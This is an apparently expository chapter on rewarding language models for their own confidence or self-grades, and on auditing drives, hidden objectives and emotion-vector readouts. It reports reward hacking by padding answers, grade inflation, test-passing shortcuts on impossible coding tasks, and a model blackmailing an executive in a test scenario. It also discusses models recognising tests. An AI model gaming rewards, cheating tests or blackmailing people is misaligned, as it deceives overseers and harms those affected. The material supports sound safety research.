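Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on internal signals too. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from this distribution. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the distribution is the policy. Developers often improve a model's math skills by rewarding answers that match an answer key. Many questions have no key, so some researchers instead reward the model's confidence, and others reward the grade it gives its own answers.

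### Curiosity with the sign reversed

"Confidence" here is a number calculated from the model's probabilities, and it becomes a motive signal once training uses it as a reward. A simple version is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer:

r = (1/n) Σ log pᵢ

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. Surprisal, the curiosity reward described earlier, is −log p, so apart from the averaging this is the same quantity with the opposite sign. Curiosity rewards surprise, and confidence rewards its absence. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) remark on the reversal themselves: exploration methods mostly maximise entropy, while their method minimises it.

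Rewarding confidence makes sense because language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, and their confident answers are more often right. But the reward doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so a model can easily raise it by writing predictable text, for example by repeating itself, whether or not the text answers the question. Schmidhuber's agent had the same problem in the dark room, where everything was easy to predict. A curious agent has the opposite weakness and can exploit its reward by seeking out noise.

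### Self-certainty and the Intuitor method

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a measure called *self-certainty*:

self-certainty = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/V) Σⱼ log(V·pᵢⱼ)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j at position i. The formula measures how far each distribution is from one in which all tokens are equally likely, and averages this over the answer.

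With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a score of 0. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the score is about 2.1. If those probabilities change to 0.9997 and 0.0001, the score rises to about 5.5, although the model would choose the same token almost every time in both cases. The score grows without limit as the unlikely tokens become less likely, unlike the homeostatic reward, whose total cannot exceed the starting drive.

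Zhao and colleagues call their training method Intuitor. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. The software calculates the self-certainty of every answer.
3. For each problem, it subtracts the average score of the seven answers and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

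The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO normally scores answers by whether they are correct. The table compares the two rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, after training on mathematics only.

| Test | Before training (%) | Rewarded for self-certainty (%) | Rewarded for correct answers (%) |
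|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

Rewarding the model for self-certainty worked nearly as well in mathematics as rewarding it with the answer key, and better on code. Self-certainty also separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones more clearly after this training than after training with the key. A smaller model gained even more, rising from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K, but it had initially answered chat prompts with mostly repetitive nonsense, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to reply properly.

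### Certainty without correctness

Zhao and colleagues also found several ways the method can fail. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty scores. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answers. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so adding easy text raises it. If a 400-token answer averages 20, another 400 tokens that average 30 bring the score to 25 without improving the answer.

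The exploit did not appear when the model in training scored its own answers, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes along with the model prevents it. Results from their larger models cast doubt on this conclusion. Under the original settings, a model with 7 billion parameters solved its assigned problem and then started on an unrelated one, even though it was scoring itself. It did this before any training, and more as training went on. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per problem fixed this. With these changes, the model trained on self-certainty scored 75 per cent on MATH500, matching the one trained with the answer key.

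Intuitor uses the self-certainty score only to determine how much weight each sampled answer gets. Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the network directly to increase the score, which lets training sharpen the probabilities without finding a better answer. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

Other measures of confidence led to other exploits. When a small model was rewarded for low entropy, it ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. Rewarding the total log-probability of an answer made answers shorter, since every extra token lowers the total. Dividing by the length removed that bias, but answers then became too long.

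### Early gains and later losses

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed several models through longer training on three confidence rewards: self-certainty, low entropy and average log-probability. The table shows MATH500 accuracy for models trained on the self-certainty reward. "Instruct" marks a model that developers had already trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Start (%) | 20 steps (%) | 40 steps (%) | 80 steps (%) |
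|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |

Four of the five models ended below their starting point. The fifth had already been trained extensively in mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this knowledge protected it. The choice of signal also mattered. When rewarded for low entropy, Qwen3-4B still scored 78.8 per cent after 80 steps, although its score on the harder AIME competition problems had fallen from 50 to 31 per cent. Rewarding self-certainty does not always lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on the same problems and its accuracy remained stable over two passes through the data, so the outcome evidently depends on details of the set-up.

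Most of Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came from better formatting rather than more right answers. At the start, 291 of 496 answers were right, but 31 of these were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 steps, 289 were right and only one of them was in the wrong format. After 40 steps, the number of right answers had fallen to 261 according to the paper's breakdown, though its text gives 235.

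Zhang and colleagues attribute the later losses to overconfidence. As entropy falls, models use fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. In Qwen3-1.7B, these words fell from 5.4 to 3.4 per cent of the text over 80 steps. In one problem, the task was to find the remainder from dividing a long polynomial. The untrained model found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training for low entropy, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it set up the calculation correctly, but added the x terms wrongly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

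They tested the role of entropy by blending the weights of a base model and its instruct version. Blends that started with an entropy of 0.489 or more improved in training, while those at 0.436 or less improved little or not at all. This fits the explanation, but blending also changes what a model knows and how well it follows instructions, so the test doesn't show that entropy caused the difference.

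### A filter for misleading confidence

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest divergence between confidence and accuracy. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with Intuitor, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73.4 per cent to zero. In another of the paper's comparisons, accuracy with Intuitor fell only from 69.7 to 62.7 per cent.

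In one example, an early version of the model correctly listed the proper divisors of 284 (the numbers smaller than 284 that divide it exactly) as 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. The final version calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list, then repeatedly "confirmed" the incomplete list. The self-certainty of this wrong answer was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the earlier, correct one.

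Lu and colleagues also prove that steady training on self-certainty can raise accuracy at first and then destroy it. Their proof uses a toy model that writes two tokens. The first token is B, C or W, and only C is correct. The model is least certain about the second token after B, more certain after C and most certain after W. Relative to B, training multiplies the odds of C by e^θ and those of W by e^(2θ), where θ grows as training continues.

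| θ | Chooses B (wrong) | Chooses C (right) | Chooses W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At first, training mainly replaces uncertain wrong answers with more certain right ones. Later it replaces those right answers with wrong ones that are even more certain, so self-certainty keeps rising as accuracy falls. The example leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model and uses numbers chosen to produce this result, so it proves only that such a reversal is possible. It still shows why a good correlation between confidence and accuracy at the start of training may not last.

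The proposed repair, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares certainty across whole answers instead of using one average. It sorts each answer's tokens from most to least certain and averages certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens spread along this ranking. An answer beats another if it scores higher in at least eight of the ten windows. It earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. Answers shorter than 550 tokens are ineligible, and SIF skips any problem where all eligible answers earn the same reward.

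SIF raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on 12 mathematics and science tests from 39.2 to 45.3 per cent by the end of training, while the best version from Intuitor reached 43.5. SIF also scored higher on two other small models. Final accuracy was still low with simpler changes. It was between zero and 15 per cent when 10 to 40 per cent of answers were randomly discarded, and 6 per cent when the two most certain answers in each group received a reward of 1, though each of these controls had only one run.

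SIF still rewards only certainty. It stops a few very certain passages from deciding the result, but a wrong answer that is more certain throughout would win every comparison. Training lasted only 115 steps, and Lu and colleagues offer no proof that accuracy would hold up in longer training.

### Evidence that confidence helps, and how far it scales

Prabhudesai and colleagues report much better results. They rewarded low entropy in six instruct models and found gains on nearly every test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, rose from 76.2 to 82.3 per cent on MATH500 and from 11 to 27 per cent on 30 AIME problems. Rewarding the model only for formatting its answers correctly raised the scores to 77.4 and 15.6 per cent, so formatting cannot explain all of the improvement.

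The two groups measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the decline that Zhang and colleagues saw in an instruct model. Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained and tested models on the same questions, without using the answers in training, because they wanted the models to adapt to those questions. Only GSM8K had separate training and test questions. On that benchmark, five of the six models finished within one percentage point of the format-only version, though most already scored above 85 per cent and had little room to improve. The sixth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, reached 49.2 per cent, against 39.3 for format alone. The evidence for better reasoning on new questions therefore rests largely on one model. Prabhudesai and colleagues also warn that overconfidence can make the method "fail catastrophically".

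This pattern fits a broader analysis, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026). They find that internal rewards bring early gains but hit limits as training scales up, though these rewards remain useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions. They also see preliminary signs that external checks could avoid these limits by using tasks where verifying an answer takes less computation than finding it.

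Rewarding curiosity instead of confidence or grades would not remove the problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes novelty bonuses that reward a language model for improbable tokens. A model can raise this kind of bonus by writing incoherent text. Other bonuses measure the novelty of a whole line of reasoning, which is harder to inflate with odd words, but the survey presents it as an open question whether they capture meaningful novelty.

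### Models that grade their own answers

A model can inflate a self-assigned grade more easily than its self-certainty, because it can just write a higher number. Suppose a model writes an answer and then grades it between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. It can always give itself a 1, and honest grades for imperfect work average less than 1. The earlier proof by Africa and Ting therefore applies, and the model maximizes its reward by always awarding 1, whatever its answer.

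Africa and Ting tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements:

- An external score set the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- The model graded its answer, but the external score set the reward.
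- The model's own grade set the reward.

The two arrangements with grades used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from how the grade was used. The researchers measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. When grades set the reward, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Llama's rewards for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under external scoring.

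Separating the grade from the reward reduced inflation to about 0.55 for summaries and to around zero or below on the other two tasks. The 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the external score for summaries, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a reference text and can be low for a good summary that uses different words. Both arrangements used the same score, so this does not affect the comparison between them.

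Mistral's arithmetic accuracy stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its own grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no extra reward in this setup. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and training did not push it towards wrong answers.

They also caution that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a *situationally aware* model, one that recognises its circumstances, including how people will use its output. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it, even if the grades never affect its reward. Their experiments did not test this argument, which is about future systems.

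### How language models compare with grid-world agents

Unlike Metoyer's agents, a language model needs no special action to change its signal, because every token it writes affects its confidence. This makes the exploit harder to remove. Metoyer could penalise each press of the reset, but there is no single token to penalise for false certainty. The penalty for moving away from the original model discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. Self-grading is more like the grid worlds in this respect, because the grade is a separate output that a designer can disconnect from the reward.

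Padding an answer with a solved problem is a farming exploit, because the added text is easy to predict and the scorer measures that correctly. A model that gives up on the task and awards itself full marks is instead wireheading by input tampering.

The failures also differ. Most of Metoyer's agents kept acting almost at random and passed up reward. Qwen3-1.7B could already solve most of its problems, but lost that ability as its choices became less random. More reward would not have led it back to correct answers, because self-certainty rewards right and wrong answers equally when the model is equally certain of them.

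## What a motive readout can and cannot prove in an audit

Qwen3-1.7B's self-certainty kept rising as the model lost its ability to solve mathematics problems. Metoyer's grid-world agents likewise kept their needs low while failing their task. Anyone who watched only the internal signals would have concluded that both systems were doing well. This matters for *audits*, in which someone examines a system to find out what it is pursuing. Explicit drives look useful for that purpose because an auditor can look up their values, but how much those values prove depends on what else the auditor can measure.

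### Why visible drives look easy to audit

An ordinary trained network's behaviour comes from a very large number of unlabelled weights. The network has no variable called "goal", so an auditor has to infer what it is pursuing. An agent with a hunger or tension variable seems easier to understand.

In *Persona, Ego, Shadow, and Self*, Litchiowong (2026) proposes an agent with four "proto-emotional" numbers: valence, arousal, accumulated tension and a short-term running total. Litchiowong argues that agents without an explicit internal state like this are less transparent. Four modules named after Carl Jung's concepts turn the numbers into changes in the policy. The "Shadow" module, for example, makes the agent's choices more or less random. Litchiowong plans to remove or freeze each module and observe what changes, but the paper is a short proposal without results.

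*Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes a fuller design. Unmet needs produce drives, and a memory of similar past situations adds a positive or negative "hunch". The drives and the hunch together select a general policy, such as "approach" or "flee", which the agent turns into a specific action. Borotschnig points out that engineers can read any variable in an artificial system exactly and change it at will, neither of which biologists can do with an animal.

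Borotschnig also lists audit indicators in a table. An auditor might count how many modules use each internal signal, or check whether text from a debugging display has ended up in the training data. These indicators concern features that major theories associate with consciousness and that the design tries to avoid. They do not test whether a drive's value is accurate, so a robot could pass every one of them and still show a hunger of zero with a flat battery.

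### Three steps from a number to a motive

Suppose an auditor sees that the warehouse robot's hunger is 0.05 and concludes that the robot is keeping itself charged. This conclusion takes three steps:

1. The variable has this value.
2. The condition it stands for holds, so the battery really is nearly full.
3. The agent is pursuing that condition, so the robot acts in order to keep its battery full.

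The first step needs only a working log, while the second needs a measurement of the battery itself. The third depends on what the robot would do in other circumstances. If someone moved the charger, a robot pursuing a full battery would look for it. A single reading, however accurate, can't distinguish that robot from one that has broken down on its charger, which also has a full battery but isn't pursuing anything.

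Each way of gaming a signal breaks this inference in a different place.

| Case | Does the variable have this value? | Does the condition hold? | Is the agent pursuing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture: robot parked at its charger, hunger near 0 | Yes | Yes, the battery is full | Probably, but it delivers no parcels |
| Capture: agent at a noisy TV, curiosity high | Yes | No, there is nothing left to learn | No, it stays for the surprises |
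| Farming: agent dropping and re-grabbing a key, grasp need near 0 | Yes | Only literally, since it has just picked up the key | No, it never uses the key |
| Tampering: agent pressing a reset, all needs near 0 | Yes | No, the button changes nothing in the grid | No |

The first step holds in every row, so more accurate logging would not help. The parked robot may pass all three steps. In that case, the auditor's only mistake would be to add a fourth step, inferring that a robot looking after its battery must also be doing its job.

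Some designs make the second step uncertain even before any gaming occurs. In Litchiowong's agent, tension can accumulate from prediction errors or from unmet needs, so a high value could mean the agent is confused or deprived. The task reward also feeds into the four numbers, and the update is the same whether the agent earned that reward or farmed it.

Training can also change what a variable does, so after enough training its name may no longer describe its role accurately. Litchiowong would allow engineers to set the modules by hand and fine-tune them later. Borotschnig warns that learned components may come to carry information that the design was meant to exclude.

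### How much a reading should change an auditor's mind

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | first) / P(evidence | second)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the evidence is worthless for choosing between the two explanations, however precise the measurement.

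The reset experiments supply real numbers, because the experimenter knew which agents had a button that set their needs to zero. Suppose an auditor doesn't know whether an agent had the button and starts with even odds. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents without the button learned the task, against 2 of 80 with it. If the auditor finds that the agent has learned the task, the ratio is

(71/80) / (2/80) = 35.5

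and the probability that it had no button rises from 50 to about 97 per cent. Failure is weaker evidence in the other direction. It is 8.7 times as likely with the button as without, which gives a 90 per cent probability that the agent had one. It is weaker because nine agents without a button also failed, by farming the key.

The ratio of 35.5 is rough because it depends on only two successes. A standard 95 per cent interval for a rate of 2 in 80 is about 0.3 to 8.7 per cent, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 300. Even a ratio of 10 would make task success useful evidence.

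The agents' own satisfaction is much less useful. Metoyer reports that the mean return from the needs, out of a possible 0.75 per episode, was between 0.71 and 0.74 in the settings with a reset. It was between 0.56 and 0.74 in the settings that had no reset and where every agent learned the task. Suppose an auditor passes any setting with a mean return above 0.5. All of these settings would pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.

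Raising the passing threshold to 0.71 would make the test worse. All the settings with a reset would still pass, but at least one of the successful settings without it would fail, so a pass would, if anything, be evidence that the agent had the reset. In the later experiment with searched drives, agents similarly earned slightly more from their needs with the reset than without it.

The overlap is expected because the total reward from the needs depends only on the starting and final drives. As Metoyer notes, these returns therefore show only that the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved. With fast-growing needs and advantage normalization on, the median agent pressed the reset about 173 times per episode, but an agent that picked up the key once, opened the door once and reached the goal could have nearly the same total reward from its needs.

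Averaging the drive over time does not solve the problem. For agents with the reset, the typical average was between 0.018 and 0.043. Successful agents without the reset started from a drive of 0.75 and took about 20 steps per episode. If such an agent needs five steps to reach the key, its key and door needs alone keep the drive at 0.5 or more during those steps. Its average over the episode is then at least 5 × 0.5/20, or 0.125. By this measure, it looks much less satisfied than the agents with the reset, even though they fail the task.

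### Counting resets is not enough either

An auditor might instead count how often agents press the reset button. In one setting, with slow-growing needs and normalization off, agents with a working reset pressed it on a median of 9.6 per cent of steps, compared with 8.1 per cent for agents whose button did nothing. The medians are close, but the two groups did not overlap. Every agent with a working reset pressed it on at least 9.2 per cent of steps, and none of the others exceeded 8.6 per cent.

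An auditor with 40 comparable runs could therefore separate the two groups with a threshold of 9 per cent. The same threshold would fail with normalization on, because agents with a working reset then pressed it on only about 6 per cent of steps, so all of them would be classed as innocent. Such a threshold is useful only if the auditor has already run the same experiment with and without the exploit.

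How often an agent presses the button is a poor guide to whether it is also doing its task. Two agents learned DoorKey despite having the reset. In the slow-growth setting with normalization on, the successful agent pressed the button on 6.7 per cent of steps, the highest share of the 20 agents in that setting. In the fast-growth setting, the successful agent had the lowest share, 21.7 per cent. An agent that finishes quickly can have a high share after only a press or two.

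Policy entropy separated the groups better. In each of the four settings, every agent with the reset ended training with higher entropy than every agent without it. This follows from Metoyer's significance tests, which gave the smallest p-value possible for two groups of 20. But the higher entropy reflects the lack of skill that came with the reset, not the pressing. The nine farmers chose their actions much less randomly than the agents that failed with a reset, so an auditor looking for high entropy would have missed them.

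### What can be said for readouts

The drives still helped agents learn DoorKey when no reset was available. The readout was informative in those runs because an agent could lower its needs for the key and the door only by handling those objects. An auditor can rely on a drive's readout to the extent that someone has ruled out other ways to lower the drive.

A named variable also gives the auditor a prediction to test, which an unlabelled network does not. The formula specifies which events should lower each need, so the auditor can check whether those events occurred.

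Auditors can also catch problems by reading several signals together that they would miss by reading only one. When Metoyer looked at the needs of farming agents separately, the need to grasp averaged between 0.10 and 0.33, but the need to explore stayed above 0.9 and the need to open doors stayed at 1. Someone who saw only the first number would think the agent was doing well, but all three together show that it was stuck on one activity.

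An auditor who sees the needs at each step can also use them to detect resets. Picking up a key and opening a door are different actions, so an agent cannot do both in the same step. If both needs drop to zero at once, real events cannot explain both drops. Averages over an episode do not show whether the drops happened in the same step.

More signals do not always mean more evidence, though, because an auditor can multiply likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent under each explanation. An agent with a reset button can set three needs to zero with one press, so its three low readings amount to a single observation. If each low reading alone were three times as likely in an agent doing its task, multiplying the ratios would give 27 and overstate the evidence.

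### Checks that would have caught the failures

The most useful check is a measure of outcomes that the agent's drives do not feed into. For DoorKey, this is whether the agent reached the goal. It would have caught the 78 agents that failed with the reset and the nine that farmed the key. For language models trained on their own confidence, checking answers against a key held back from training would have revealed the falling accuracy.

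Outcome measures miss tampering by an agent that still does its job. For example, when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, all 20 of Metoyer's agents learned the task, but 7 kept pressing the reset. This is harmless in a grid world, but an auditor checking whether a system will interfere with its own monitoring would want to find those seven agents.

Outcome measures can also be too narrow. In an experiment described below, researchers counted how often a language model blackmailed an executive. Under one intervention, the model often emailed the executive's secret to the whole company instead. This did not count as blackmail, so the researchers would have underestimated the misconduct if they had not read the transcripts.

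A second check is to *log why a need fell*, not only that it fell. The software already calculates relief from events and applies resets separately, so a log could record the two in different columns. This would have exposed every press, including those by agents that completed the task, but not farming, because each pick-up is a real event. To detect farming, the auditor also needs to count repeats, using a rule that, unlike Metoyer's, does not mistake unskilled agents for farmers.

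Metoyer combined both kinds of evidence in the follow-up study, applying the label "wireheading-like" only if agents with the reset button did clearly worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, and the median agent still pressed the button more than once per episode late in training. Either result alone could have an explanation other than wireheading. Even both together don't prove that the agent was pursuing relief, since an agent acting at random for hundreds of steps also presses the button many times.

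*Forcing the variable to a value* addresses that third step more directly. An auditor can set the robot's hunger to 0.9 while its battery is full. If the robot leaves its work and drives to the charger, hunger influences its behaviour. If nothing changes, the variable may have little or no effect on what the robot does. Candia-Rivera makes a similar distinction between internal variables that control behaviour and "passive telemetry" that only reports on it.

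This test suits Metoyer's agents because their policies receive the needs as an input. An auditor could raise all three needs to 1 and see whether the agent presses the reset button more often. An agent that had learned to relieve its needs with the button should press it more, while one acting at random should not. The result would help show whether these agents learned to tamper or failed to learn, but Metoyer does not report such a test.

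If an auditor forces a robot's hunger signal high and the robot goes to the charger, this proves that the signal influences its behavior, but not whether the robot is seeking a charged battery or a low hunger value. To find out which, the auditor has to give the robot an exploit that lets it lower the value without charging.

To use a *planted exploit*, the auditor adds a harmless shortcut and observes whether the agent takes it. Metoyer's reset action is an example, and it exposed a weakness in the searched drives that their good results on three tasks had not revealed. However, a planted exploit tests only for the kind of gaming that the auditor thought of. Metoyer also trained new agents with the reset action present, so the experiment tested how a reward and a learning algorithm behave together. It does not show what an already trained agent would do when it first encountered the reset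 action.

The last check is to *keep the audited readout out of the reward*. Training pushes a system towards whatever raises its reward, so a readout that is part of the reward is weaker evidence. Separating grades from rewards reduced grade inflation in Africa and Ting's language models, though some inflation remained on some tasks. Borotschnig recommends strictly one-way telemetry, where the system never receives its own status reports as input, and warns that dashboard data can accidentally leak back into training.

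A drive cannot satisfy this rule by itself, because it is meant to enter the reward and change behaviour. This makes hunger informative about motives, but it also means that training can reward the robot for distorting it. The practical solution is to measure the underlying condition twice, so that the robot learns from its hunger variable while the auditor reads a separate voltmeter with no connection to the reward.

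### Auditing objectives that nobody labelled

Most language models have no designed drives, so there is no labelled number to check. Auditors instead have to find out whether the model has learned an objective its developers did not intend.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's objective without being told what it was. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The result shows that such discovery is possible, but it comes from four teams and one model.

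*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to admit to it. The auditor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses after each investigation. The investigation counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the target's internal activity did less well overall. They helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference for models trained on examples of the behaviour.

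One reason is that useful evidence did not always lead to a correct conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes neglected a tool, could not tell its signal from noise, or saw relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. Similarly, an auditor who can read a motive signal may still fail to identify the motive.

These success rates limit what a clean audit can prove. Suppose an auditor with the best tool recognises every correct guess and never raises a false alarm about a harmless model. The auditor would find nothing in 42 per cent of models with a hidden behaviour and in all harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio in favour of harmlessness is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. A clean audit would therefore lower a 10 per cent chance of a hidden behaviour only to about 4.5 per cent. With conversation alone, the ratio is only 1.6.

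Both assumptions are generous. A real auditor with ten guesses would not know which one was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Without that rate, the strength of a positive finding as evidence is unknown.

The planted behaviours need checking too. AuditBench includes versions of its models based on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these before using them. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If a model barely shows its planted behaviour, a failed audit is weak evidence about the auditor's ability.

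### Readouts of learned emotion concepts

Researchers have also looked inside language models for something closer to a drive. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They worked through 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate":

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character felt that emotion.
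2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on those stories and averaged it.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to one of them, called an emotion vector.

The strength of that pattern at any point in a text serves as a readout. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. No designer built this variable, unlike the hunger variable in a robot. Its name comes from the stories used to find it.

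The researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. In a transcript where the model cheated, the "desperate" readout rose as its attempts failed. The readout was high when the model decided to use a formula that worked on the test lists but not on lists in general, and it fell once the tests passed.

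*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar case. The model had to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. Its "desperate" readout rose as the model repeatedly failed, then dropped sharply when the model adopted a trivial shortcut.

In both cases, the fall in the readout resembles the fall in a need after a reset, because the number improved while the problem remained unsolved. An auditor who looked only at the end of the transcript would see low desperation, as one might also expect after an honest success. The resemblance to a reset is limited, though, because nobody rewarded these models for lowering the readout, and neither transcript shows that they cheated to lower it.

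Sofroniew and colleagues then added the vector to the model's internal activity, a technique called *steering*. Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly increased it. Increasing "calm" reduced cheating. This is good evidence that the patterns influence behaviour, which a correlation alone could not show.

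The study also supports using internal readouts, because when the researchers increased the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated in text that read as composed and methodical. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, suggests monitoring such vectors as an early warning. A strong rise in "desperate" could prompt someone to check the model's output more closely.

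To judge how strongly an alarm indicates a problem, an auditor would need to know how often the readout rises when nothing is wrong. Anthropic mentions that the "desperate" readout also became active when the model noticed it was using up its token budget during a long coding session. The published results don't include a false alarm rate, so an auditor can't use them to calculate the likelihood ratio for an alarm.

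The second step is also uncertain, because the vectors don't respond only to the model's own situation. In another test, the model played an email assistant that was about to lose some of its access and could blackmail the executive responsible. The "desperate" readout rose sharply when the model read a message in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, so it was tracking the executive's desperation. The readout was also high later, while the model planned the blackmail, but we can't tell from the number alone whose desperation it represents.

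The effects of steering also do not form a simple scale from good to bad motives. An unsteered early version of the model chose blackmail in 22 per cent of trials in one scenario. Moderately increasing "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and a similar increase in "calm" reduced it to zero. But increasing either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while increasing "angry" raised it at moderate strength and then lowered it, apparently because extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. The researchers had to use an early version because the finished model often recognised the scenario as a test and so rarely chose blackmail. Planted temptations are therefore weaker evidence about a system that can tell it is being tested.

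*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether these patterns work like emotions. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation. The paper finds mixed evidence for this in Claude, whose patterns change its output without reorganising its processing in this way. If that is right, "desperate" names a cause of behaviour, and an auditor should be cautious about treating it as something the model is trying to reduce.

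Sofroniew and colleagues also advise against training models simply to show less negative emotion, because a model might learn to hide the expression while the underlying pattern remained. The same risk is a reason to keep a drive's readout out of the reward, but here it applies to a variable that nobody designed.

### Which kind of failure is easier to notice

Engineered drives and learned objectives tend to mislead an auditor in different ways. A gamed drive produces a reassuring number with a familiar name, such as a hunger of 0.05. The auditor may not look further, because nothing about the number suggests that anything is missing. An unsuccessful search for a hidden objective produces no such number, but the auditor may treat the lack of a finding as proof that there was nothing to find. The calculation above suggests that it should change the odds only slightly.

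The engineered readout's failure is therefore probably the harder one to notice when the auditor has only the readout, but the easier one when the auditor also has an independent measurement. Checking whether the agent had reached the goal was enough to discredit Metoyer's readout, and the formula for the needs then showed where to look for the cause. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective in a language model may have no equivalent check. A model with a rare or subtle aim can do well on every ordinary test, and the auditor has no formula specifying what should have happened instead.

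No study has yet given auditors the same system with and without labelled drives and compared how often they were misled. Such a comparison would need some agents that do their task honestly and others that capture, farm or tamper, and auditors would have to judge each agent before seeing its results. It would also measure false alarms, which neither the reset experiments nor AuditBench were designed to measure.
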